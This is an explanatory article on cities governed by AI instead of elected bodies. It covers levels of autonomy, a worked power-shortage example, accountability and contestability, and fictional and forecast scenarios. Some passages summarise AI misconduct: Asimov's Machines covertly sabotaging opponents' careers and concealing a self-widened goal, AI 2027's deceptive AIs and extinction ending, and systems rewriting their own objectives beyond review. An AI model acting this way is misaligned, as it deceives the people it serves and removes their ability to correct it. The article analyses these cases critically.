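# Cities governed by AI instead of elected institutions

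## What counts as a city governed by AI

A city governed by AI is a settlement in which AI systems, rather than elected bodies, set policy, divide resources and keep order. No such city exists yet. The idea predates the technology, and between 1971 and 1973 Chile's government built Cybersyn, a computer network to help it manage the national economy. In 2006 the sociologist A. Aneesh called rule by software "algocracy". Founders and governments have since announced projects that borrow parts of the idea, including Sensay Island, a planned settlement in the Philippines to be governed by AI copies of historical figures; the United Arab Emirates' programme for AI in government; and Albania's Diella, a software "minister" for public procurement.

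Planners use a related term, "autonomous city", more loosely. *Autonomous cities and AI* (Geray, 2026), a guide for the United Nations initiative United for Smart Sustainable Cities (U4SSC), defines it as a city whose systems, such as transport, energy and water, each run themselves to some extent. A mayor and council can keep all their powers in such a city, and Geray thinks they must. Geray also calls the concept "largely exploratory".

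An AI-governed enclosed city is a bounded settlement where AI decisions on policy, resources and public order take effect without an elected body's approval.

- The AI decides, and does not only advise.
- Its decisions bind. A binding decision changes what a resident may do or receive, without a further human choice.
- A boundary makes residents depend on one system for housing, power, water, income and movement.

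### Deciding and binding

Deciding is different from binding. Several American states use software to work out who qualifies for public benefits. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) classes these systems as hand-coded, meaning that programmers wrote every rule. The output binds, because a refusal can stop a family's money. But the software does not decide in the relevant sense, because people chose the rules (and sometimes coded the law wrongly). An AI could also decide without binding anyone, for example by drawing up a ration list that every household was free to ignore.

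*The Algorithmic State Architecture (ASA)* (Engin, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between three kinds of government. In government *through* algorithms, software does a defined task under direct supervision, as when a tax office uses it to apply fixed rules to standard returns. In government *with* algorithms, people and software work in partnership, as when planners consider a model's forecasts in their own deliberations. In government *by* algorithms, the system does much of the deciding and humans supervise it.

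Job titles reveal little about who governs, because an official may have to sign every proposal and still decide nothing. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, worry that people whose only role is to approve will drift into rubber-stamping. This is part of a wider tendency, called automation bias, to accept a machine's output when one should question it. An assessor therefore learns more from the log than from the organisation chart, because the log can show how many proposals the official changed and how long each review took. The AI is making the decisions if the official changed none of the last thousand proposals and spent forty seconds on each.

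A teaching case in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates a binding decision. A city of twelve million people has a hundred thousand cameras. When a face or number plate match scores above a threshold in a policy table, an enforcement system issues a penalty notice, suspends the person's transit pass and flags the person for police attention. The city exempted this class of action from review by officials, so a traveller loses the use of the pass before any human knows about it.

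The enforcement system in that case is an AI agent, meaning an AI system that carries out a series of actions towards a goal using tools such as databases and payment systems. The term has no agreed definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) notes that OpenAI stresses independent completion of a user's tasks, while Anthropic stresses that the language model directs its own process and use of tools. For a city, the difference between these definitions matters less than the difference between an agent and a chatbot, because an agent with access to the register of passes can suspend a pass, while a chatbot only returns text.

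### From tool to full autonomy

According to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), the practice of grading how much engineers leave to machines began with Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely, and the levels of driving automation later gave regulators a similar tool. For cities, *Urban AI Governance Must Embed Legal Reasonableness for Democratic and Sustainable Cities* (Mushkani, 2025) sets out four tiers, numbered 0 to 3: tool, assistant, associate and pioneer.

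Mushkani adapted these tiers from work on robot scientists but left out the top level. *Scaling Laws in Scientific Discovery with AI and Robot Scientists* (2025) has five levels, and the highest needs no human. Mushkani's pioneer still works under people who review strategic outcomes, which makes sense in a paper that argues for democratic control. A city without elected institutions might not keep those reviewers, so the scale needs a further level, 4, for full autonomy.

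A power shortage on a cold night shows what changes from one level to the next. In a hypothetical enclosed town, 4,000 homes draw an average of 1.5 kilowatts each, or 6 megawatts in total. The clinic, waterworks, greenhouses and workshops draw another 4 megawatts. At one in the morning, a generator fails and supply drops to 8 megawatts. A person or an AI system has to cut demand by 2 megawatts before the whole grid shuts down.

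At level 0 the AI measures the power shortage and forecasts how long it will last, and the duty engineer works out who loses power. At level 1 the AI also drafts plans. One plan shuts the greenhouses and workshops, so the town loses a crop and a night's wages. Another switches off a third of the homes at a time, so each goes dark for twenty minutes every hour. A third plan leaves the best-insulated homes without power until morning. A human picks one. Geray calls this kind of arrangement human-in-the-loop, meaning that the AI has no authority to carry anything out.

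At level 2, the council has approved rotation as the rule for shortages, and the AI carries it out. The AI chooses the order of the blocks, opens the breakers and wakes the engineer only for exceptions, such as a flat with a dialysis machine. Its decisions are now binding, because no person chooses which flats lose power, but the council still sets the policy. The weak point is that the AI has to recognize the exceptions. Feng and colleagues say it is still an open question how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to need approval.

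At level 3, the AI sets the policy. It drops rotation and tries cutting off the heaviest users, which no one on the council had considered. To choose a rule, it needs an objective function, a formula for scoring outcomes whose result it tries to maximise. Suppose the formula counts heated homes. The heaviest users draw 3 kilowatts each, so cutting off 667 of them saves as much power as cutting off 1,333 average homes. The new rule scores better because more homes stay heated. Some of those 667 homes use more power because they house large families or sick people, which the formula does not count. Rotation would have scored better if the formula had rated the town by its coldest home.

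Rotation and the heavy-user rule are both allocation mechanisms, which are rules that use information about needs, wishes and supplies to decide who gets what. The shadow price of a scarce resource is how much the objective would rise if one more unit were available. On this night, the shadow price of a megawatt is about 333 homes, the number of dark homes it would relight. The council sees all of this only at its monthly review, long after the night is over, and may well forbid the new rule then.

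At level 4 there is no review. The AI makes the rule, applies it, and may also rewrite the objective function. Accounts differ on what people can still do. In Geray's human-out-of-the-loop level, they can neither monitor nor intervene while the system runs. Feng and colleagues leave their "observer" the activity logs and an emergency off-switch. On a cold night that switch would be of little use, because it stops the system that runs the heating. The town needs an override, which is the power of named people to stop or reverse one of the system's decisions. They could then restore heating to a single block and leave everything else running.

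A town at level 2 already passes the tests of deciding and binding for the routine work it has handed over, and a town at level 3 passes them for policy too. Different functions can be at different levels, with heating at 2 and zoning at 1, and Mushkani advises cities to start low and move up in steps. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Developers can require even a very capable system to ask before every action. Full autonomy is therefore a choice that a founder has to defend, however good the technology is.

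### Why the boundary matters

An ordinary power company can also misjudge demand on a cold night, but in the enclosed town one operator controls all the supplies, leaving is hard, and no second authority can correct an error.

Putting a household's services under a single operator can make wrongful cutoffs rarer but more severe. Suppose five separate providers handle housing, power, water, income and transport, and each has a 1 per cent chance in a year of wrongly cutting the household off. If the mistakes are independent, about 4.9 per cent of households lose at least one service that year, but the chance of losing all five is one in ten billion. If one resident record controls all five services with the same 1 per cent error rate, only 1 per cent of households are wrongly cut off, but each of them loses all five services. Real providers share some data, so their mistakes are not fully independent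 and the true gap is smaller. A founder could honestly quote the lower error rate without mentioning that each error cuts off every service, which matters most to the household concerned.

Physical systems also fail together. Geray points out that in any city, trouble in the energy grid can spread to transport, health services, digital connections and public safety. Outside an enclosed town, a hospital with its own generator or a neighbour with a wood stove may limit the damage. Inside one, the number of such fallbacks depends on what the operator chose to build.

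An enclosed town is also harder to leave. A resident of an ordinary town who loses heat can drive to a relative's house. In an enclosed town, the system that turned off the heat may also control the shuttle, the door pass and the account that would pay for a hotel room, and the resident's home and job are inside. An island, or a private zone where the employer is also the landlord, can be enclosed in this sense without a dome or a wall. People moving away is normally a sign that a town is working badly, but that sign disappears when residents have too much to lose by leaving.

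If the record wrongly lists a flat as empty, people need a way to challenge the error and have it corrected. Ordinary cities have regulators, courts and higher levels of government for this, though these are often slow. In a fully enclosed city, the complaint goes back to the system that made the mistake, and that system's own records are the evidence.

Integration has real advantages, since a single operator can delay water pumping, warm buildings ahead of a cold front and dim offices before it changes anything in homes. Songdo, a planned city in South Korea, runs AI across transport, buildings, energy, water, waste and public safety, and U4SSC's *Autonomous urban systems in Songdo, Republic of Korea* reports 30 to 40 per cent lower building energy use and 10 to 20 per cent less congestion. These figures are average gains from coordination and don't measure how a household fares when the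 system is wrong about it.

Feng and colleagues suggest that a fully autonomous agent may be acceptable in a closed environment that keeps its actions from affecting the outside world. They have simulations and software sandboxes in mind. Their reasoning does not support enclosing a city governed by AI, because the agent's actions would still affect the residents.

### The morning after

By morning the town has its power back, but an old man is in hospital with hypothermia after his flat, which the system had listed as empty, went without power.

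Accountability means that an identifiable person or body must explain a decision and face consequences if it was wrong. Rystrøm and colleagues describe an unsettled debate over whether to hold accountable the official who relied on the output, the agency that deployed the system, or the vendor that built it. AI agents make the question harder because responsibility spreads over a long process in which no single moment of decision stands out. In a town without officials, the most obvious person to hold accountable is also missing.

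Contestability is a resident's practical ability to challenge a decision and have it changed. A hearing in March, for example, does not help a man who needs heat at two in the morning. *The urban right to AI* (2026) lists channels for notice, contestation and remedy among the things a city can set up for AI in public space. Notice comes first because people cannot challenge a decision they do not know about.

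Legitimacy is the right to rule, which is different from ruling well or being obeyed. Even if the AI's plan were the best available, the record were correct and everyone complied, the AI, or the founder behind it, might still have no right to impose the plan. The question of legitimacy becomes urgent under lock-in, when people can no longer change the arrangement they live under.

### Where present cities and chatbots fall short

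Today's smart cities mostly fail the test of deciding, and they also fail the test of enclosure. Shanghai comes close to having one system. Global Issues' *Building the smart city* (2026) describes a single platform there for transport, infrastructure, emergency response and public services, but services can share a platform without sharing a decision-maker. Mushkani describes the typical smart city as one where analytics support human officials, one subsystem at a time. Songdo's planned layout brings it nearer to enclosure, but its residents can move away, and South Korean courts and elected authorities have authority over its systems.

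AI already makes binding decisions in a few narrow areas. An adaptive traffic signal, for example, controls when drivers have to stop, but this is far from governing a city. *Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (2026) finds that municipal AI in that country is mostly modular and task-specific, and that cities use it largely to help rather than to control. In *Urban Artificial Intelligence*, Cugurullo (2020) described self-driving cars, robots and "city brains" as taking urban governance out of human hands. The American evidence does not support that so far, though it covers only one country and the technology is changing quickly. In June 2026, Rystrøm and colleagues judged that AI agents in government were still at a very early stage.

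Government chatbots fail all three tests. New York City's MyCity chatbot wrongly told business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. An owner who followed this advice would have broken the law and taken money from workers. But the chatbot could not change the law or anyone's entitlement under it, and the owner was free to ask somebody else.

Official guidance for cities that go further with AI still assumes that a human government oversees it. In November 2026 the United Nations telecommunications agency, ITU, listed a report on city AI agents that sets out four risk tiers and 18 areas of good practice, to support services that stay accountable to people. If a founder removes the elected body, the city loses the institution that the people applying these safeguards would normally report to.

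### What an assessor asks

Geray suggests that a city score the autonomy of each of its systems and combine the scores into a weighted average. The guide also warns that a respectable average can hide weak governance in a critical service. It is therefore better to assess an AI-governed enclosed city one question at a time.

1. Who gave the founder the authority to hand public decisions to a machine, and who can take it back?
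2. What does the objective function count, who chose it, and which allocation mechanism divides housing, power, water and income?
3. Which decisions take effect without a human choice, and what legal or physical means enforce them?
4. What trials did the system go through before people depended on it, and how closely did the trials resemble the real town?
5. Which named people hold an override, and can they understand a decision in time to use it?
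6. How does a resident get an explanation, an appeal and compensation, and does help arrive while it still matters?
7. What stops the AI, its vendor or the founder from gaining control that nobody can undo?
8. If the city ran well and its residents obeyed, would it have any right to rule them?

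## What writers have imagined, and what each scenario assumes

The fullest descriptions of life in an AI-governed enclosed city come from novelists, designers with blueprints and, since 2025, people who write forecasts as stories. The same five questions apply to all of them: who set the goal, how the place divides its goods, how it enforces its rules, who can refuse, and how it ends. Some of these works cover a planet or a continent rather than a town, and several keep a human committee in the background. They are still useful because a novelist who has to get a character through the day must settle details that a prospectus can leave out, such as what happens when a resident's bed doesn't arrive.

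### The Machine that nobody could mend

In *The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909), almost the whole human race lives underground, each person alone in a small six-sided room. Buttons bring food, music, clothes and a hot bath. A Central Committee publishes the Book of the Machine, which tells residents what button to press in any difficulty. Vashti gives lectures from her armchair and is content. Her son Kuno, whom the Machine has assigned a room on the other side of the earth, is unhappy with this way of life.

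Nobody in E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" could say what the Machine is for, beyond keeping people comfortable and keeping itself going. Its long-dead designers left full directions, but each of their successors has mastered only a portion, so people serve the Machine more efficiently every year and understand it less. The Central Committee announces the large changes, such as the abolition of the respirators that people need on the surface. Forster makes clear that the Committee does not cause these changes but yields to pressures whose origin nobody knows. On the scale from tool to full autonomy, the Machine has gradually reached full autonomy without anyone deciding that it should.

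In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", goods are free and all alike. Vashti would like a smaller bed, but beds are the same size all over the world, and a second size would require vast alterations to the Machine. Only births and deaths are rationed. The Committee refuses Kuno's request to become a father because he is the wrong type, and the Machine refuses Vashti euthanasia because deaths may not outnumber births. Examiners put strong infants to death on the grounds that an athlete could never be happy there.

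The rules hold because of the boundary with the outside world. The penalty for serious offences is Homelessness, which means expulsion into the outer air, and residents believe that the air kills everyone. When Kuno climbs out through an old ventilation shaft without a permit, the Mending Apparatus comes after him, a swarm of long, white, worm-like machines that repair the hole and drag everything loose back down it, including Kuno, ferns and brushwood. Forster needs no police in this scene because the machines retrieve the missing resident as part of the repair.

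In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", the complaints procedure breaks down before the Machine does. Vashti hears gasping sighs in her music and tells the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises to fix the problem shortly. When nothing happens, she threatens to go to the Central Committee, but learns that it accepts personal complaints only through the committee she is complaining about. That committee will forward her complaint "in its turn", and it refuses to tell her whether anyone else has complained. Because of this secrecy, people troubled by the same fault never find out that they share it, and a friend who hears a jarring noise cannot tell whether it is inside the wall or inside their own head.

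Then people get used to the faults. Vashti comes to hear the sighs as part of the melody, and others put up with mouldy artificial fruit and stinking bath water. An operator who only counted complaints would see the number rise and then fall, and might conclude that someone had fixed the problem.

The residents in E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" get used to other faults, but they can't get used to going without sleep. When beds stop appearing anywhere in the world, they first suspect that someone is meddling and call for that person's death. The Committee then confesses that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending. This calms everybody, and a famous lecturer proposes that they stop pressing their complaints out of sympathy with the apparatus. Someone proposes asking the people of Sumatra to study the central power station, which is in France. Communication fails next, then light and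 air. Vashti's door still opens at the end because it works on a simple hinge that doesn't depend on the power station. She and Kuno die in the tunnel outside, but Kuno has met people living on the surface, so the belief that kept everyone indoors was wrong.

In "The Machine Stops", Forster makes collapse more likely by giving his Machine no rival, no spare and no engineer who understands all of it. A real operator would probably watch for faults more closely than his committees do. But the loss of skill is easy to believe because it requires no malice. People stop visiting the surface because they see no use in it, then they lose their respirators, and after that nobody can survive outside long enough to learn how to live there. Anyone assessing a real plan can ask who repairs the repair system and when those people last did it by hand.

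### Who chose the goal

In Isaac Asimov's story *The Evitable Conflict* (1950), four Machines, one for each region of the world, coordinate the economy under a goal that people wrote down. The First Law of Robotics forbids them to harm a human being, or to let one come to harm through inaction. War and unemployment have ended, but Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, notices small errors, such as a surplus of steel and a canal behind schedule. He suspects that members of the Society for Humanity, a movement against the Machines, are ignoring the Machines' advice in the senior posts they hold.

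The robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out a different explanation. The Machines allow for disobedience in their calculations, so the errors are deliberate. Each one makes a member of the Society lose a little standing, or a job, which gradually removes the Machines' opponents from positions where they could do damage. Calvin, who approves, concludes that the Machines have widened the First Law to protect humanity as a whole, and that they keep quiet about it because the knowledge would hurt people's pride.

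This outcome has some merit, since the harm is tiny, nobody dies, and the alternative in Asimov's world is a return to war. But Byerley can no longer tell whether a steel surplus is a mistake or a policy. The Machines replaced the goal people gave them with a broader one that no person reviewed, and he cannot find out how they now define the good of humanity.

The designer Jacque Fresco thought there was hardly any choice of goal to make. *Looking Forward* (1969), which he wrote with Kenneth Keyes, follows a couple through a twenty-first-century society without money, where a central computer called Corcen coordinates production. Fresco later drew circular "cybernated" cities for the Venus Project, in which sensors send data on soil, water, energy and stocks to computers at the centre. In his view, decisions in such a city would come from measurement, much as an engineer works out the thickness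 of a beam, and politicians would have nothing left to do.

Measurement is a reasonable way to decide the thickness of a beam, and probably more of city government than politicians like to admit. It is not enough when people want different things. Sensors can show that a riverside plot is dry enough to build on and that four hundred people walk there on Sundays, but they cannot settle whether the plot should become flats or stay a park. That depends on how much homes matter compared with a place to walk. Somebody has to set that weight in the objective function, and it is hard to see who would do so in Fresco's city.

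### What abundance leaves to divide

Marshall Brain's *Manna* (2003) contains the most detailed accounts. Its narrator, Jacob, lives in a vast American warehouse for people who have lost their jobs to machines. Two visitors offer him a place in the Australia Project, a new society founded by a programmer named Eric Renson. Renson sold a billion shares at $1,000 each, one for each future resident. He bought 1.5 million square miles of outback for $250 billion and made a billion people self-sufficient for about $600 billion. That $600 per person is only possible because robots build everything, including more robots, from materials that the company owns and recycles without end. The scenario assumes this automation, which is the hard part of the project.

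Each resident receives 1,000 credits a week and need not work. An outfit costs 6 credits and most housing costs between 100 and 500 a week, so someone in a 500-credit home could still buy eighty-three outfits every week. Prices cover only the resources used, with no profit. When Jacob asks what stops him from demanding a huge house on a thousand acres, he is told that the credit limit does. The limit is needed despite the abundance because the project ends up with the whole continent, about two billion acres, or two acres per shareholder. A thousand-acre estate would take the land of five hundred people.

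Equal credits work well for allocating things that robots can copy. New ideas also get a fair trial. If someone proposes a restaurant, the robots simulate it, ask a thousand people whether they are interested, open one branch and copy it if it does well. Forster's Machine, which supplied only one size of bed, had no such process. Credits work less well for things that nobody can copy. If ten people wanted the only house on a headland, the robots would need an auction, a queue or a lottery to choose among them, because a price that covers only building materials and energy does not rise with demand. *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast that reaches a similar abundance by different means, addresses this scarcity more openly. In its scenario everyone has enough, but Manhattan penthouses become even harder to afford.

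In the 1976 film *Logan's Run*, a computer runs a domed city where time is the scarce good. Residents live in comfort until they are thirty, when they enter a public ceremony called Carousel, expecting to be reborn, and die. A crystal in each resident's palm changes colour to show how much time is left. In the 1967 novel by William F. Nolan and George Clayton Johnson, the limit is twenty-one and there is no dome. The age limit applies equally to everyone and requires very little information, but those two virtues guarantee little on their own.

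### Watching people and stopping them

Fresco expected police and prisons to fade away once a city ended scarcity, because he assumed that scarcity causes theft and most violence. The other writers are less hopeful. Brain's city is as rich as Fresco's but has the most intrusive police of all.

One of Renson's nine principles is that nothing is anonymous. One log records every walk a resident takes, and another records who looks up those records. Residents also accept an implant called Vertebrane, which replaces three bones in the neck and carries every signal between brain and body. Robot referees watch the feed from each person's senses. In Brain's account, a referee that sees a man running at someone with a raised bat can cut the link between his brain and his muscles, take over his body and hold him for retraining. Linda, Jacob's guide, presents Vertebrane as a system its user always controls,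 then describes the referees a few minutes later without noticing any conflict.

The referees can be defended by their results, since the project has had no murder in years and a full recording clears an innocent suspect at once. But the man with the bat may have been running to stop a fight. The referee acts on a forecast, its decision binds before any human hears of it, and the evidence comes from the same network that made the decision. Brain does let residents help make the rules. Linda says everyone is involved, and newcomers' training covers voting. Judged by who makes policy, the Australia Project is only partly governed by AI, though its enforcement runs without people.

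Jacob also asks what would stop someone from seizing the system and turning its users into zombies. Linda, who admits that she is no engineer, answers that the robots learn and judge as a mind does, never blindly execute a program, and follow a stricter moral code than most people. Brain lets the answer stand, although the scenario depends heavily on it. Today's language models also learn from examples, yet attackers can still steer them with carefully chosen text. Human minds are no safer in this respect, since people fall for fraud.

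The physicist Max Tegmark sketched a milder version in *Life 3.0* (2017), which describes about a dozen futures and asks readers which they would want. In one, a benevolent AI dictator runs the earth and divides it into sectors, including ones for art, religious life, pleasure and learning. A few rules apply everywhere, and each sector adds its own. Everyone wears a bracelet through which the AI can watch and, if necessary, punish them. People keep control of their own bodies, unlike under Brain's referees, but the AI still does the watching, judging and punishing, and nobody is in a position to correct it.

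### Who can say no, and who can leave

In Tegmark's sectors, residents who hate the local rules can move to another sector, which is more freedom than most of these writers offer. They still live under the AI, which runs every sector and lets nobody build a rival. Another of Tegmark's futures divides the land into machine-only, mixed and human-only zones, and property rights keep the peace between them. People there can live without advanced machines, but their safety depends on far more capable neighbours continuing to respect their property rights.

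Arthur C. Clarke's *The City and the Stars* (1956) explores how a sealed city might change. Diaspar has stood on a desert Earth for hundreds of millions of years, and a Central Computer maintains it from stored patterns. The computer also stores the residents and brings them back for one long life after another, with a built-in dread of the world outside. The designers knew that such a city would stagnate, so they created a Jester who was allowed to cause disorder. They also arranged for the city to produce, at very long intervals, a Unique, a person with no earlier lives and no dread. Alvin, a Unique, finds a way out, discovers another human society, and brings the two back into contact.

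Diaspar is the rare machine-run city that opens up without collapsing, but the credit goes to its founders, who planned for a rebel and chose what kind he would be. The residents could not have asked for Alvin, and most are horrified by him. The delay before he appears is absurdly long by human standards.

Refusal has worse consequences in other stories. Kuno risks death, and so do the "runners" in *Logan's Run* who flee before they turn thirty. Asimov's opponents are free to refuse, but their careers stall. Brain's Jacob can turn the offer down, but he would then remain in the warehouse he has tried for a year to escape. He has to sign Renson's nine principles before he can leave, so it is hard to call his signature a free choice of government.

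### Zones in the scenarios of 2025 and 2026

Recent writers have mostly replaced the sealed city with the special economic zone, an area where a government suspends some of its ordinary rules to attract industry. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, includes such zones in both of its endings.

In the ending where America races China, both countries create zones in 2028 for factories and laboratories, where AI is the central planner and red tape is waived. High salaries and shares draw in workers who have lost their jobs elsewhere. An AI called Agent-5 directs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses, down to the details of construction. Agent-5 still needs permission for high-level decisions, but the authorities almost always give it. By 2029 the zones are crowded with robots, so governments open more around the world. In 2030 a successor AI gets permission to expand onto land where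 people live, and a few months later it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. The scenario assumes that elected governments keep the right to refuse until almost the end, but stop using it because the AI's advice is so good.

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, people keep control of the AI through an unelected Oversight Committee. When voters ask who controls the AIs, the Vice President alludes to experts who understand the technology and argues that Congress would be too slow. The committee keeps the 2028 election mostly fair. *AI 2027* sketches one path in which the committee later gives up its power and another in which it uses that power to end democracy, and leaves the reader to decide between them. Inside the special economic zones, AIs watch factory workers through cameras and tell them exactly how to install each piece of equipment, much as they do in the other ending.

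The zones also appear in a good outcome that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the team behind the scenario, described in The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). In it, most people's lives go on largely as before, near special economic zones full of highly efficient robots. The team developed this further in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 and which the team offers as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), published with the plan in July, calls it a wish list. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the team wants the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown".

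Plan A confines the AI industry, rather than people as in Forster's story, to zones monitored by the countries that signed the treaty. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, reports that in 2032 the American cap is 80 million robots, a permit for one robot costs about $200,000, and each citizen receives a dividend of $45,000. All those permits together would be worth $16 trillion, close to the cost of paying the dividend to 340 million people for one year, though the dividend recurs annually and the permit payment may not. These sums suggest that everyone outside the zones would depend heavily on what the zones produce. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, note that only 8 per cent of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. Governments could still stop the machines, since the deal provides for destroying them if it breaks down,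 but that would be much cruder than an override and would eliminate most people's income.

Many people in Plan A also move into arcologies, very dense new settlements, and about 99 per cent of the world becomes some kind of preserve. *The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040*, a critical essay also on LessWrong, finds this the least explained part of the plan. Either the old places die economically and people drift away, or someone negotiates their removal, and the essay asks who decides whose neighbourhood becomes a warehouse. A further worry in the discussion below the essay is that the plan relies on strong property rights to protect people, yet puts the arcologies where planning law cannot block them, although planning law is one way residents protect what they share. Plan A gives little space to consent to the move, which is notable in a scenario that takes governance seriously.

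*Another AI Soft Landing Scenario Exploration* (Kelley and Inteligencia, 2026) comes closest to describing a private, enclosed city governed by AI. Kelley and Inteligencia expect national governments to react too slowly to job losses, and regions to split into three types. Some city-states tax automation to fund a basic income. Others ban machines from work such as teaching and law, and live on the premium that outsiders pay for human service. Where local government fails altogether, corporations run gated enclaves that proprietary AI networks own, police and optimise. Residents there give up their data and privacy and do constant gig work in exchange for drone security and a basic living. Kelley and Inteligencia compare these enclaves to nineteenth-century company towns.

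They close by promising that people will increasingly get to choose their tribe, which conflicts with their account of the enclaves, where trapped workers risk everything to cross into a territory that pays a basic income. People can choose only if the enclave lets them leave and another place lets them in. The essay offers little evidence that any of this will happen, and its editor's note calls it one possible future. Kelley credits Google's Gemini with helping to clean up the article and make the images. The picture could still prove right, but it is best read as an illustration of a widely shared worry.

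### What the writers take for granted

Nearly all of these imagined cities are rich. Kelley's enclaves are the main exception, and even there the owners do very well. Abundance lets a writer skip the decisions that would take up most of a real administrator's day, such as which homes lose power on a cold night. A real founder would start with debts and a fixed water supply, and would have to get the city through its first winter.

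The machine's goal is usually simple too, such as comfort in Forster, peace in Asimov, or equal shares in Brain. The special economic zones in the race ending of *AI 2027* exist to build more factories. Hardly anyone writes a scene in which two residents want incompatible things, both have a point, and the machine has to decide against one of them. Tegmark and Kelley come closest, but both resolve the conflict by sending people who disagree to different places.

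Most of the stories also assume that the machine is skilled. Asimov's Machines can calculate the exact setback that will sideline an opponent, and the AIs in *AI 2027* deceive people almost flawlessly. Even Forster's Machine runs for centuries before it fails. Few of the stories include a system that is good on average but wrong about one household, such as one that lists an occupied flat as empty. Brain nearly rules out such errors, since a full record settles every question of guilt in his story. These books would prepare a reader for a tyrant or a collapse but not for a clerical error, which, judging by the record of ordinary computer systems, is the problem a resident of an AI-governed city would meet first.

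The writers disagree about what makes a city good or bad. For Fresco it is science, for Clarke it is whether the founders planned for change, and for Brain it is ownership. The robots in the American half of *Manna* are much like those in the Australian half, but in America a few people own them and keep everyone else in warehouses. Widerquist, reviewing the book, reads it as a thought experiment about two ways a society could respond to machines replacing nearly all human labour, and as an argument for a basic income. The contrast is instructive, although Brain arranged it, and even the Australians, who own the robots equally, are in a weak position to object when each has a referee implanted in the spine.

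### How much a scenario can prove

A story can refute a claim that something is impossible by describing one coherent case, however unlikely. A founder who says that a city which repairs itself will never need people who understand it has to answer Forster, who described one way for that to go wrong.

A scenario's assumptions matter a great deal to anyone deciding whether to build or permit such a city. Each added condition can only lower the scenario's probability or leave it unchanged. The review of Plan A on LessWrong gives about a 70 per cent chance that the plan leads to many comparable AIs rather than a dominant one, and about a 70 per cent chance that reliable lie detection arrives in time. If these are independent, the chance of both is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 per cent. A third condition with the same odds, perhaps that the treaty holds, would lower it to 34 per cent. The true figure may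 be higher, because good lie detection would help the treaty to hold.

Adding details to a scenario can't make it more likely, but readers tend to feel that it does. In a 1983 study by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, one group of professional forecasters gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations with Washington than another group gave to a break in relations for any reason. The invasion supplied a cause, which made the story easier to believe. A vivid account of a zone or a dome has the same effect.

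Writers also choose their scenarios for reasons other than likelihood. CFG's *The future of AI* presents five scenarios for policymakers, chosen partly for plausibility and partly for being varied and thought-provoking. That is sensible for testing a policy, but it means that the number of scenarios sharing a feature doesn't show how likely that feature is. Because writers have read each other, three books with a central computer are not independent evidence for one.

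*AI 2027* has a better claim than most scenarios to count as a forecast. Astral Codex Ten credits it with predicting the rapid rise of coding agents in early 2026. That success concerns what AI can do, so it gives much less reason to trust the scenario on how governments would run a zone. *AI 2027* acknowledges that its later chapters are less reliable, comparing them to guessing the chess moves of a far stronger player. The project also explored many other branches and invites readers to write their own.

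The table sets the works side by side. For *Life 3.0* it covers the benevolent dictator, and for Kelley and Inteligencia the corporate enclaves.

| Work | Who set the goal | Division of goods | Enforcement | Who can refuse | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forster | Designers now dead; nobody understands the whole | Free and identical | Expulsion to the surface; repair machines retrieve fugitives | Kuno, at the risk of death | Collapse, with survivors outside |
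| Asimov, *The Evitable Conflict* | People, then the Machines, which widen it | The Machines coordinate production | Small, hidden setbacks | Anyone, at a cost to their career | Peace that nobody can check |
| Clarke, *The City and the Stars* | Designers long dead | The city makes what residents want | Built-in dread of the outside | A rare Unique, by design | The city reopens |
| *Logan's Run* (film) | Unknown founders | Comfort for all until thirty | Belief in rebirth; armed hunters | Runners, at the risk of death | The computer fails and people walk out |
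| Keyes and Fresco | The designers, who treat it as a matter of science | Free, without money | Little need expected | Unclear | Contentment |
| Brain | The founder, with rules that residents help to make | 1,000 credits each a week | Total logging; referees that can seize the body | Newcomers, who must otherwise stay in the warehouse | Contentment |
| Tegmark, *Life 3.0* | The AI's designers | The AI provides plenty | Bracelets that watch and punish | Anyone may change sector, but not ruler | Left open |
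| *AI 2027*, race | Governments on paper, the AI in practice | High pay in the zones; basic income outside | AI directs each worker; robots outmatch people | Officials, who almost never do | Human extinction, or close to it |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown | An unelected committee | Basic income, with great inequality | AI surveillance | The committee, and perhaps Congress | Left open |
| AI Futures Project, Plan A | Governments, by treaty | Dividend; tradable robot permits | Monitored zones; destruction of machines if the deal fails | The governments that signed | Handover to trusted AIs around 2040 |
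| Kelley and Inteligencia | The corporation | A basic living in exchange for data and gig work | Drones and private AI policing | Those who risk escape | Left open |

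## Who could found such a city, and with what authority

Eric Renson, the founder in Brain's *Manna*, buys half a continent before he builds anything on it. Real founders have less freedom because states already claim almost every habitable place on earth and enforce those claims with courts, tax inspectors and police. A founder can ask the state for a grant of power, buy land and rule as its owner, declare a new country, or join an outside administration that stronger governments impose. Adding AI doesn't create another route, because someone must hold authority over the residents before giving any of it to a machine, and they can give only the authority they have.

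### Where the authority comes from

Most special economic zones begin with a grant of authority from a state. UNCTAD, the United Nations trade body, counted nearly 5,400 of them in 2019, and most do little more than cut taxes and speed up customs. Dubai's financial centre also has its own commercial courts, which work in English, though UAE criminal law still applies there. In 2009 the economist Paul Romer proposed charter cities. A poor country would set aside thinly populated land, an outside government would help run it under a new charter, and people would move there if they liked the rules.

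The state that grants a city its authority keeps final power on paper, since a later parliament can repeal the grant. Whether residents vote depends on the charter. In Hong Kong, Romer's best-known example, residents had little say in choosing their government under British rule. Founders like this route because foreign banks and courts will deal with a city backed by a state. The arrangement fails when a contract or treaty makes repeal ruinously expensive, so an assessor should read the investment agreement as closely as the charter.

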